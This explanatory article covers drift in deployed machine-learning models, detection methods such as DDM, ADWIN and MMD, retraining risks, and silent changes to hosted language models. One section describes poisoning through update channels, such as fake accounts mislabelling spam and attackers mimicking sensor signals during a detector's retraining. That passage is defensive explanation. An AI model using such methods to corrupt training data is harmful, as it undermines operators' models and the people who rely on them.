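# Model drift in deployed neural networks, and updating them through active learning or online reinforcement learning

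## What is model drift, and how are deployed models updated?

Model drift is a change over time in the accuracy or behaviour of a deployed machine-learning model. It has two sources. The world can come to differ from the training data, so that an unchanged model makes more mistakes. Alternatively, someone can change the model or the software around it, so that the same question gets a different answer. Operators usually respond to the first problem by retraining the model on recent data, which carries its own risk because some of that data comes from people the operator does not control.

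A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers in it, its parameters (or weights). Give it an input $x$, say the text of an email, and it computes an output, say a probability that the email is spam. Training means choosing the parameters. The developer collects $n$ examples, each pairing an input $x_i$ with its correct answer or label $y_i$, and picks a loss function $\ell$, which is large when the output is far from the label. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ in many small steps to bring down the average loss:

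$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

After training, the operator deploys the network by running it on new inputs that nobody has labeled yet, usually without changing its parameters.

The network depends on its training data through that average. A kind of email that makes up 10% of the training set gets 10% of the weight, and a kind that never occurs gets none, so training does not push the parameters towards handling it well. The parameters also reflect how common each class was. A network trained on 20% spam will lean further towards labelling a doubtful email "spam" than one trained on 5% spam. So training can at most achieve a low loss on new examples from the same source as the training data. Statisticians write that source as a joint distribution $P(x,y)$, the probability of meeting input $x$ together with correct answer $y$. Data drift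 is any change in $P(x,y)$ over time.

### Which part of the distribution changes

The joint distribution splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

The first version multiplies the probability of each input by the probability of each label given that input. The second multiplies the probability of each label by the probability of each input given that label. The types of data drift are named after the factor that changes.

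In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes but $P(y\mid x)$ does not. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the example of pictures of cows standing on beaches. A model may fail on these pictures because its training data included few like them, even though the correct label is still "cow".

In label shift, the share of each class $P(y)$ changes but $P(x\mid y)$ does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained in August on X-rays of which 0.1% show the disease. In January the same detector reports pneumonia in 5% of patients. The detector has not changed, so the mix of patients must have, although pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray. Because pneumonia was rare in the training data, the detector may be underestimating the true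 rate. Label shift can also be present from the first day of deployment because, according to the same paper, developers commonly train vision systems on equal numbers of each class, although classes are rarely balanced in practice.

Concept drift is a change in $P(y\mid x)$, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, if emails about a parcel waiting at the depot were nearly always genuine last year but mostly come from fraudsters this year, the correct label for the same text has changed from genuine to fraudulent.

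These categories overlap. By Bayes' theorem, $P(y\mid x) = P(x\mid y)P(y)/P(x)$, so a change in the class shares usually changes $P(y\mid x)$ too, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out. For example, a cough is stronger evidence of pneumonia during a pneumonia epidemic, even though the symptoms of pneumonia are the same as before. The exception is when the input fully determines the label, in which case the assumptions of covariate shift and label shift can both hold, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) observes. As a rule of thumb, the book suggests that label shift is the reasonable assumption when the label causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms. It makes sense to reserve "concept drift" for changes that new class shares cannot explain, because the remedies differ. An operator who learns the new shares can correct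 for them with arithmetic, whereas *Shift Happens* (2021) describes concept shift as hard to adapt to in general, because the relation between inputs and labels has changed in some unknown way.

Definitions of concept drift and data drift vary across the literature. According to *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, most existing definitions count any change in $P(x,y)$ as concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) also uses this broad definition, and distinguishes "virtual" drift, a change in $P(x)$, from "real" drift, a change in $P(y\mid x)$. An operator can detect virtual drift without labels but typically needs them to detect real drift. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in its guidance on AI data security, defines data drift more narrowly as change in the input data only, although its list of causes includes a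 change in how inputs and outputs relate.

### A spam filter, worked through

If 200 of 1,000 emails (20%) are spam, a filter that catches 90% of the spam and wrongly flags 5% of the 800 good emails will send 180 spam emails and 40 good ones to the spam folder. Of those 220 emails, 82% are spam.

If spam falls to 5% of the mail and nothing else changes, 1,000 emails include 50 spam emails, of which the filter catches 45, and 950 good ones, of which it flags 47.5 on average. Only 45 of the 92.5 flagged emails, or 49%, are now spam, although the filter's parameters are the same and spam reads as it did before. This is pure label shift. The filter still catches 90% of spam and flags 5% of good mail because its output depends on an email's class only through the text. Lipton et al. state in a short lemma that if the texts within each class look the same as before, a fixed filter flags each class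 at the same rate as before.

Then the spammers change their wording, and the filter catches only 60% of their emails, or 30 of the 50. It lets 20 through, up from 5. It still raises 47.5 false alarms, so 30 of the 77.5 emails it flags, or 39%, are spam.

| Per 1,000 emails | Spam sent | Spam caught | Good mail flagged | Share of flagged mail that is spam | Emails sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
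| At launch | 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 94.00% |
| Spam falls to 5% | 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% | 94.75% |
| Spammers also reword | 50 | 30 | 47.5 | 39% | 93.25% |

Overall accuracy, shown in the last column, can be a misleading measure of how well the filter works. In the second row, accuracy rises even though a much smaller share of the emails in the spam folder are spam. In the third row, it falls by only 1.5 percentage points even though the number of missed spam emails quadruples. If the spammers had reworded their messages when spam was still 20% of the mail, the filter would have missed 80 spam emails and accuracy would have dropped to 88%.

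The rewording cannot be label shift alone, because $P(x\mid \text{spam})$ has changed. If any reader would always have called the new messages spam, and they are just new to the filter, the rewording is covariate shift. If the spammers have copied the wording of real parcel notices, the same text is spam more often than before, which is concept drift. Real spammers presumably do some of both.

### A fixed model or a changing one

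The filter is the same function in all three rows of the table. People also use "model drift" to mean that the function itself has changed. Users can easily confuse the two because in both cases they see answers that used to be good become worse or just different. In principle, a simple way to tell them apart is to save a set of inputs and run them again later. A fixed model will treat them as it did before, apart from any deliberate randomness in its output, while a changed model may not.

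The second sense matters a great deal for hosted systems. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on users' interactions with it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues say in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they can ship a new version as often as every five hours, all under one product name. A programmer who compares Composer on Monday with Composer on Friday may therefore be comparing two sets of parameters. Silent updates, which are changes to a hosted system without a public version and date, make such comparisons harder.

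### Four routes for updating

Updating a model requires a learning signal, which is information about which outputs were right or wanted. Update methods differ in who provides this signal and how long it takes to change the model's parameters.

Scheduled retraining is the simplest way to update a deployed model. The operator gathers recent examples with their labels, trains the model again, and replaces the old version. The labels come from paid annotators or from events, such as whether a borrower repays a loan. The update is delayed by the wait for labels plus the wait for the next scheduled run. In a variant, the operator retrains when a drift test detects a change, rather than on a schedule. *Cluster-Specific Localized Drift Detection for Efficient Batch Model Adaptation* (2026) reports that a 2014 survey by Gama and colleagues calls this variant "active" adaptation, which is unrelated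 to active learning, and calls continuous updating "passive" adaptation.

Active learning is a way of spending a limited labelling budget. An algorithm chooses which unlabelled cases people should label next, typically those expected to improve the model most, so fewer labels are needed. For example, the spam filter's operator might pay for labels on 100 doubtful emails and skip 900 obvious ones. People still supply the labels, so the speed of updates depends on how fast they work and how often the operator retrains the model.

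In online reinforcement learning, users provide the training signal through their behavior, usually without intending to. The operator converts this behavior into a numerical reward and repeatedly updates the model to make higher-reward outputs more likely. Cursor, for example, uses this method for its Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit for the programmer to accept or reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes 1.5 to 2 hours. According to the post, most other providers of large language models train on fixed datasets or paid labels and release a new named model every few months.

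The remaining route is adaptation without labels. Nobody says which answers were right, and the operator relies on the incoming inputs plus an assumption about what has not changed. Under label shift the assumption does a lot of work. Write $s$ for the unknown share of spam. The filter flags a fraction $r = 0.9s + 0.05(1-s)$ of all mail, which gives

$$s = \frac{r - 0.05}{0.85}$$

When the flagged fraction falls from 22% to 9.25%, the formula correctly gives $s = 5\%$ without any newly labelled emails. Lipton and his co-authors generalise this to any number of classes and prove that the estimate converges on the true shares as data accumulate. The method works even with an inaccurate classifier, as long as its outputs distinguish the classes to some degree.

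With the new shares, the operator can retrain on the old examples with new weights, so that each old spam email counts for $0.05/0.20$, or a quarter, of what it did before. Alternatively, the operator can leave the parameters alone and correct each output using Bayes' theorem, which takes effect immediately. An email that the filter scored at 60% likely to be spam then drops to 24%. The second method requires calibrated scores, meaning that 60% of the emails scored at 60% are spam. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) therefore calibrates the scores on held-out training data first.

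If the assumption fails, the correction can do harm. After the spammers reword their emails, the filter flags 7.75% of mail, and the same formula gives a spam share of 3.2%, although the true share is still 5%. The operator would then lower every spam score further, when more spam was already getting through.

### Poisoning, and what freezing a model prevents

Poisoning means supplying training data, labels or feedback to change what a model learns. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, places poisoning in the training stage. For deployed models, it lists evasion attacks, which alter an input so that the model gets it wrong, and privacy attacks, which extract information about the model or its training data.

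New inputs cannot poison a frozen model, one whose parameters nobody updates after release, because processing an input does not change the parameters. A spammer can send a frozen spam filter a million emails without changing how it treats the next one. The spammer can still evade the filter by finding wording it fails to catch. Freezing also does not undo poisoning that happened before release. And a system with frozen parameters may still read from a live database or a stored conversation, so outsiders can affect its answers without changing its parameters.

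Retraining on live data opens an update channel, a path by which data from outside the operator reach a deployed model's training. Suppose the spam filter's operator retrains it on users' "not spam" clicks. The spammer can then register accounts and mark spam as "not spam". If those accounts supply 20 of the 1,000 labelled emails in an update, the poisoning ratio (the attacker's share of the data) is 2%. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns of this risk. Its *Machine learning principles* count as continual learning any case in which data collected during operation affect a model's behaviour, and advise developers to treat a retrained model as a new one. The guidance also recommends continual learning as a remedy for drift and notes that a changing model is harder for attackers to target.

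Retraining a model to keep up with drift can expose it to attack. Vassilev and his co-authors describe detectors that monitor industrial control systems for attacks. Operators often retrain these detectors on data from the running plant because the plant's normal signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during that retraining can train the detector to miss a real attack later.

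It is difficult to tell drift from a poisoning attack using the data alone. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests, as a rule of thumb, that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable prompt to investigate, but drift can also be abrupt, as in an outbreak of pneumonia, and an attacker who knows the rule can poison the data gradually.

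## Why does an unchanged model get worse, and how is the decline detected?

A frozen model is a fixed function, so its expected error on a fixed source of data cannot change. If its error rises by more than chance allows, the joint distribution $P(x,y)$ must have moved. (Users of a hosted model cannot take the fixed function for granted, and need other checks.)

### What moves the data

Sometimes an unchanged model gets worse because the equipment that produces its inputs has changed. Shear wave elastography uses ultrasound to measure the stiffness of a breast lump. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained several models on readings from one version of the imaging software, then tested them on 385 patients whom physicians had measured with both that version and its successor. The first reading averaged 2.95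 metres per second with the old software and 4.80 with the new, for the same lumps. With the new software, the AUROC, which is the probability that a model scores a random malignant case above a random benign one, rose from 0.902 to 0.941 for one model and from 0.872 to 0.934 for another, but fell from 0.894 to 0.847 for a third. None of the three is a neural network, but the comparison is unusually well controlled because the same patients were measured with both versions, and it shows that a large change in the inputs can help one model and hurt another.

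A decline caused by a new patient population can be hard to distinguish from one caused by new equipment. Cai and colleagues describe a neural network for diabetic eye disease that reached an AUROC of 0.99 on two test datasets but did worse in 11 rural clinics in Thailand. The patients there were different, and the imaging software may have been too.

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) built models that predict flight delays and hospital waiting times, typically less than an hour ahead. The errors of some of these models rose and fell on a 365-day cycle, although the original data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a more strongly seasonal error, with higher peaks, than the same network trained on a full year.

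Some people also deliberately try to make the model fail. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset of about a million Android apps, gives the example of SoumniBot, malware that scrambles its manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. This leaves less information for a detector that reads manifests. Malware detectors also get worse because harmless apps change. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) compared apps from each year up to 2025 with those of 2013 and found that the harmless apps had changed more than the malicious ones, most of all in which functions call which. The paper attributes this to new Android interfaces and new habits among developers. Malware researchers call all of this concept drift, though much of it is a change in which apps exist rather than in the correct label for any given app.

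### When the model changes its own data

A deployed model can also cause drift. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. Their example is a bank that judges an applicant likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Formally, they replace the single distribution $P(x,y)$ with a map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, the distribution that results when the operator deploys a model with parameters $\theta$ and acts on its predictions. The loss that matters is then the performative risk, the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

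$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)$$

Ordinary training does not account for $\theta$ appearing twice. It fits the next model to the data that the last model produced.

Suppose a group of the bank's borrowers defaults 8% of the time at the standard interest rate, and each percentage point of predicted risk raises their rate enough to add 0.2 points of actual risk. The first model, trained on the old loans, predicts 8%. The bank prices its loans accordingly, and 9.6% of the borrowers default. The bank retrains, the new model predicts 9.6%, and 9.92% default. With further retraining, the default rate approaches $8/(1-0.2) = 10\%$. Someone who looks only at the model's error can't distinguish the first rounds from a worsening economy.

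At 10% the prediction is correct and retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable: it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment generates. That is a weaker property than it sounds, because another model, with different effects on the world, might have a lower loss. They show the gap with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is either $+1$ or $-1$, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is $\tfrac12 + \mu x + \varepsilon\theta x$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the prediction pulls the coin. Under squared loss,

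$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \theta_{\text{lowest loss}} = \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ and $x = +1$, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is how often heads comes up. The model with the lowest loss predicts 83%, but heads comes up only 77% of the time. It is overconfident and still scores better because its higher prediction makes heads more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

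Repeated retraining does not always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a minimum curvature everywhere) and if a small change in the parameters causes a small enough change in the data. If any one of these conditions is missing, it can fail to converge. For instance, if each predicted point of risk added more than one point of actual risk, the bank's predictions would climb with every round. The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is generally not convex in their parameters. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) covers a wider range of models by connecting stability to regret, a standard measure of how much worse a learning algorithm does than the best single model in hindsight. However, it uses a looser kind of stability, which can apply to a probability distribution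 over several models and not just to a single model.

The framework also covers people who change their own inputs to get a better verdict, such as applicants who improve their finances before a credit check. It fits spammers less well, because Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model receives the same data whenever it is deployed. That assumption fails if a spammer learns a new trick between two deployments.

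### How fast models decay

The most quoted figure on this subject is that 91% of machine-learning models degrade over time. It comes from a paper in *Scientific Reports* by Vela and colleagues, who fitted four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets (two weather series for Basel, waiting times at four hospital facilities, flight delays at 15 US airports and the prices of 11 stocks). They observed degradation in 91% of the 128 pairs of model type and dataset, so the figure is a share of those pairs, not of deployed models. Only one of the four types was a neural network. All the tasks were regression, in which a model predicts a number, so the figure is not direct evidence about classifiers such as spam filters or about language models.

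For each pair the authors simulated thousands of deployments. They picked a random date, trained on the year before it, and measured the error some number of days later. The quantity of interest was the ratio

$$E_{\text{rel}} = \frac{\text{mean squared error at age } dT}{\text{mean squared error at deployment}}$$

The paper gives no numerical threshold for calling a pair degraded, so the 91% doesn't measure how bad the decline was. The pairs are also far from independent, since a storm or a market crash affects many airports or stocks at once.

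Most of this detail is lost when others report the result. Fiddler AI's *91% of ML Models Degrade Over Time*, a blog post from a company that sells monitoring software, describes the experimental set-up further down but presents the result as a statement about models in general. It also credits the work to "The University of Monterrey and Cambridge" alongside Harvard and MIT. The paper lists the Monterrey Institute of Technology, which is a different institution, and its "Cambridge" is the city in Massachusetts where the Whitehead Institute is located. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for tissue diagnosis, correctly treats the figure as a count of model–dataset combinations, not an estimate of how many pathology tools will degrade.

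Vela and colleagues go further and argue that ageing is separate from data drift, because models age differently on the same data. On one dataset, a neural network predicted well for about a year before its error rose sharply, while a linear model stayed accurate throughout. This supports the narrower claim that the damage from a given drift depends on the model. It cannot show that models decay without drift, because a fixed function has a constant expected error on a constant distribution. They excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the target, but gradual and seasonal changes remained.

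The decline can be steep in security. Haque and colleagues trained malware detectors on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, held back the final month of each year for testing, and ran the unchanged detectors on apps up to 2025. The results for their neural network are below. The F1 score is high only if the detector catches most malware and raises few false alarms.

| Apps from | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
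|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.2% | 2.5% | 2.6% |
| 2016–2017 | 56.6% | 52.0% | 4.0% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.6% | 64.4% | 1.1% |

The F1 column needs careful reading because F1 depends on the proportion of malware in the test set, and the researchers could not find enough malware for several of the later years. *Better Call Graphs* (2025), which describes another Android dataset with 3,897 harmless apps and only 52 malicious ones in its 2021 portion, warns that such swings in proportion may account for part of the measured decline. The share of malware missed is more reliable. By the lemma from Lipton and his co-authors, it does not change when only the class proportions change, so its rise from 2.5% to 64.4% means that the malware itself looks different.

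These are averages over years that vary widely, with a standard deviation in the missed share of 30 points for 2016–2017 and 21 points for the later period. Detectors also don't all get steadily worse with age. Kamol and colleagues trained detectors on data from 2013 alone. The F1 of a neural network using features read from the app's files fell from 90.6% in 2014 to 43.1% in 2016–2017 and 28.2% after that. But a decision-tree method that combined several kinds of feature scored 39.7% in the middle period and 47.9% in the last one. Both studies count an app as malware if at least four antivirus engines flag it and as harmless if none does, and they discard the rest. Real traffic includes those doubtful apps, so detectors probably perform worse in practice.

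*Moirae* (2026) also reports a decline on other malware data. A detector trained on apps from 2011–2016 correctly classified 92.46% of apps from 2017 but only 61.50% of apps from 2021.

Models seem to decline more slowly in hospitals. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites a study that followed four models for two and a half years and found that they could stay effective for over a year before gradually declining. The average scores of X-ray models changed little even at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, as described below. It would be a mistake to apply one field's rate of decline to another, especially when the first field has an adversary and the second doesn't.

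### Detecting decline when labels are available

If the correct answers arrive soon after the predictions, the operator can count the model's mistakes. But error rates also vary by chance, so a detector needs a rule for how large a rise indicates drift. Gama, Medas and colleagues proposed a simple one, the Drift Detection Method, in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004).

After $i$ labelled cases the model has an error rate $p_i$. If the cases are independent, the standard error of that rate (its typical chance deviation) is

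$$s_i = \sqrt{\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{i}}$$

The detector stores the values of $p_i$ and $s_i$ from when their sum was lowest, as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It issues a warning when $p_i + s_i$ reaches $p_{\min} + 2s_{\min}$ and declares drift at $p_{\min} + 3s_{\min}$. The operator then trains a new model on the cases that have arrived since the warning. If the error falls back after a warning, the method treats the warning as a false alarm.

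Suppose the low point comes at case 1,000, with an error rate of 5%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95/1000}$, or 0.69 percentage points, which puts the warning level at about 6.4% and the alarm level at about 7.1%. The detector adds the current standard error to the running error rate before comparing it with these levels, so a running error rate of about 6.3% triggers the alarm. If the model suddenly starts getting 20% of new cases wrong, the alarm comes after roughly 100 new cases.

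However, the running rate is an average over the model's whole history, so recent errors change it less as that history grows. If the rate reaches its low point at case 10,000, the same jump to 20% takes about 300 cases to trigger the alarm, and a slow drift can take much longer.

The original experiments are consistent with this. On an artificial problem with abrupt changes, the method reduced a neural network's final error rate from 35.1% to 0.2%. On the one problem with gradual changes, it reduced the error rate from 23.3% to 22.5%. Another experiment used a decision tree to predict price movements in the Australian electricity market. The tree got 18.7% of the final day wrong when trained on all the past data, and 10.4% wrong when trained on the stretch that the method selected. The lower error rate equalled the best that a search through 134 possible starting points could find using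 the final day's correct answers.

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, deals with the dilution. It keeps a window of recent results (here, a 1 for each mistake and a 0 for each correct answer) and considers the ways of cutting that window into an older part with $n_0$ results and a newer part with $n_1$. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance plausibly explains, the algorithm discards old results until they no longer do. In its basic form the condition is

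$$|\hat\mu_0 - \hat\mu_1| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac12\left(\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}\right)\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}$$

where $n = n_0 + n_1$ and $\delta$ caps the probability of a wrongful cut at any one step. The $n$ inside the logarithm is there because the algorithm tries many cuts, and each one is another opportunity for a false alarm.

The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change, so the operator doesn't have to choose its length. With $\delta = 5\%$, a jump from 5% to 20% errors after 1,000 cases takes about 350 new cases to detect. This is slower than the Drift Detection Method because the guarantee requires more cases. (A refined version that uses the measured variance needs roughly half as many.) After 10,000 cases without a change, the same jump takes about 310 new cases to detect, because a long history gives this detector a better baseline, whereas it hindered the Drift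 Detection Method.

### Detecting change without labels

Labels often don't arrive promptly, leaving the operator with only the inputs and the model's outputs. A two-sample test compares a reference sample, perhaps from the time of training, with a recent one. It produces a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same distribution. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as a detection.

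For a single numerical feature, the usual choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest difference, across all thresholds, between the shares of the two samples that lie below the threshold. Kamol and colleagues averaged this statistic over all features to measure drift from 2013. For their function-call features, the average grew from 0.0006 in the baseline comparison to 0.14 in 2025.

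Testing features one at a time misses changes in how they combine. For example, if half of all emails contain a link and half come from a new sender, the two features could always occur together one month and never the next. Each would still appear in 50% of emails, so testing either one alone would show no change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole inputs. It needs a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. With $x, x'$ drawn from the reference sample and $z, z'$ from the recent one,

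$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z)$$

This adds the average similarity within each sample, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. Let the kernel be 1 if two emails agree on both features and 0 otherwise. Two random emails from the same month match half the time, and two from different months never do, so the result is $0.5 + 0.5 - 0 = 1$. If nothing had changed, it would have been $0.5 + 0.5 - 2\times0.5 = 0$. With real samples the value is never exactly zero, so one way to judge it is to pool the two samples, split the pool at random many times, and see how often a split gives a value as large as the real one.

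Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, applied MMD to 239,235 chest X-rays from a Canadian hospital group, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. X-rays have too many pixels to compare directly, so they ran the test on a compressed version of each image together with the outputs of a network trained to detect 14 conditions. The test flagged the first wave of the pandemic after a delay, but the network's average AUROC hardly changed. This may be partly because AUROC compares the scores of sick and healthy patients, so it isn't affected by a change in how many patients are sick.

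The test's sensitivity varied widely across their simulated drifts. It detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients over 65, and they could not explain why. Sample size mattered even more. With 4,000 X-rays, which a small clinic may need months to take, the test detected a 40% increase in the share of men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried.

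Operators usually care more about whether the model is still accurate than about whether its inputs have changed. They can estimate accuracy from the model's own confidence scores, without labelling new data. If the scores are calibrated, their average equals the expected accuracy. Suppose a filter classifies 800 emails with 98% confidence and 200 with 70% confidence. Its expected accuracy is $0.8 \times 98\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 92.4\%$. If the 70% group grows to 400 of 1,000 emails the following month, the estimate drops to 86.8%.

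Estimating a network's performance from its confidence scores works only if those scores stay calibrated as the data drifts. It is most likely to work under covariate shift, the setting in which *Performance Estimation Methods for Diagnosing Model Quality Degradation under Covariate Shift* (Víquez Segura, 2023) studies such estimates. Even there it can fail, because a network can be confidently wrong about inputs unlike any in its training set.

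### Two limits

If only the correct answers change, a model's accuracy can collapse without any test on its inputs detecting the change. For example, if genuine senders stop sending parcel notices and fraudsters send the same number of word-for-word copies, $P(x)$ stays the same and only $P(y\mid x)$ changes. Every statistic computed from the inputs then has the same distribution as before, so a test on them raises alarms no more often than it would without drift. Monitoring the model's outputs or confidence doesn't help either, because a frozen model computes both from $x$.

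The other limit is false alarms. A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. An operator who tests 100 stable features every day should expect about five a day, and if the features are independent, the chance of a day without any is 0.6%. Dividing the level by the number of tests (0.05% for each feature) reduces the chance of any false alarm to about 5% a day, or about one every three weeks, but the tests then miss more small, real changes.

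Large samples cause a related problem, because a p-value depends on the amount of data as well as the amount of drift. With a million inputs on each side, a gap of about 0.2 percentage points between the two curves is significant under the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, though it is too small to matter for most models. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, separates three kinds of shift that a single alarm tends not to distinguish: shifts that a test can detect, shifts in something the task depends on, and shifts that make the model worse.

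### Late labels, and what to do after an alarm

Labels show whether a model has gotten worse, but they are often late or scarce. A bank that makes a one-year loan may wait a year to learn whether its prediction was right, so a detector that counts mistakes measures the model's performance on last year's applicants. In malware detection, labels are scarce because there are too few people to review apps. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that developers submit up to 10,000 apps a day to Google's app store and that an average company can review about 80 a day by hand. At that pace, labeling the 1,000-case baseline in the earlier example would take 12 to 13 days. Automatic labeling is faster, but Kore and colleagues point out that the labeling software can suffer from the same drift as the model.

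It is therefore sensible to use tests that need no labels to decide when to pay for labels. After an alarm, the operator can have people label a random sample of recent cases. At an error rate of around 5%, 400 labels give a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish a harmless shift from one that doubles the error rate.

Retraining a model as soon as an alarm goes off is often the wrong repair, because the cause may lie outside the model. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes three cases at the Mayo Clinic that new training data would not have fixed. The clinic monitors 17 imaging algorithms that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Weekly runs of one, which maps nerve fibres in the brain, fell to zero. Staff found that a text description on the scans had changed, so the routing software no longer passed them on. Runs of a prostate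 algorithm also fell to zero after a change in the technical architecture, and the clinic retired it because another model already did the job. In the third case, a spike in use came from one new user who was clicking on the wrong results.

When a new instrument is the suspected cause of a decline, an operator can test it directly. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* suggests processing the same slides on the old and new systems and comparing the algorithm's outputs. It treats a new scanner model as a "major change" that calls for comprehensive re-validation, and allows a lighter check for an upgrade within the same model. The breast ultrasound study was in effect such a comparison. Its results suggest that an automatic retraining rule would have replaced two models that had just improved.

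Retraining can also cause problems. The risks Vela and colleagues list include forgetting earlier material and dependence on the random starting point, and they say that hospitals and other high-risk users have preferred to avoid automated retraining for such reasons. If an upstream fault has corrupted the inputs, or an attacker has supplied some of them, retraining builds the problem into the parameters. *High Time for Pathology AI* therefore treats retraining as one option after a root-cause investigation. If only the class proportions have changed, the correction for label shift may be enough.

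## Why does a hosted model change when its user has changed nothing?

The drift tests above rely on a frozen model. An organisation that runs a network on its own computers can keep it frozen, but a customer of a hosted model can't, because the provider can change the system without changing its name. Most software reaches a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which takes in text and returns the model's reply.

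### What can change behind one name

The most obvious possible cause is a change to the model's weights. Many providers offer an alias, a name that points to whichever version they currently recommend, alongside names for fixed versions, known as snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall report in *Silent Updates* (2026) that DeepSeek moved its alias deepseek-chat through ten releases in nineteen months. DeepSeek documented those releases, so they were not silent updates, but a program that used the alias still got a different model each time.

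A provider can also quantise a model, which means storing each trained weight less precisely, say in 4 bits instead of 16. This makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its calculations. Several companies host OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model (anybody can download its weights). Abraham and Bucknall found that one host, Together AI, states that it serves the model in a 4-bit format, while another, Groq, does not publish the precision it uses.

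Other parts of the system can change while the model's weights stay the same. One is the system prompt, the instructions that the operator places before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer et al., 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which xAI's chatbot Grok ran with a modified system prompt. Two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update. Safety classifiers, which are separate models that screen requests and replies, can also change. Microsoft's Azure service has a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so Azure may block a request that the same GPT-5 model would answer elsewhere.

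Routing determines which server, or even which model, handles a request. The provider can also move a model to different chips or rewrite the code that runs it. In principle neither change should affect the answers, but chips differ in how they round numbers, and rewritten code can have bugs.

### Ordinary randomness

Two different answers to the same question do not prove that anything has changed. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It calculates a score $z_i$ for every possible next token $i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

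$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. If only two tokens are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance at $T=1$ and an 88% chance at $T=0.5$. As $T$ approaches zero, the chance of picking the highest-scoring token approaches 100%.

A hosted model's replies can vary even at temperature zero. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the size of that batch affects how the chip rounds its sums. The next request may also go to a different chip. If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can reverse their order, and then the rest of the reply can differ too. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent each prompt to two small models 20 or 30 times at temperature zero. On average, gpt-4o-mini gave about five to seven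 different texts per prompt, and Llama 3.1 8B gave two or three. The study is a small, single-author preprint that counts any change of wording as a difference, so its exact numbers deserve little weight.

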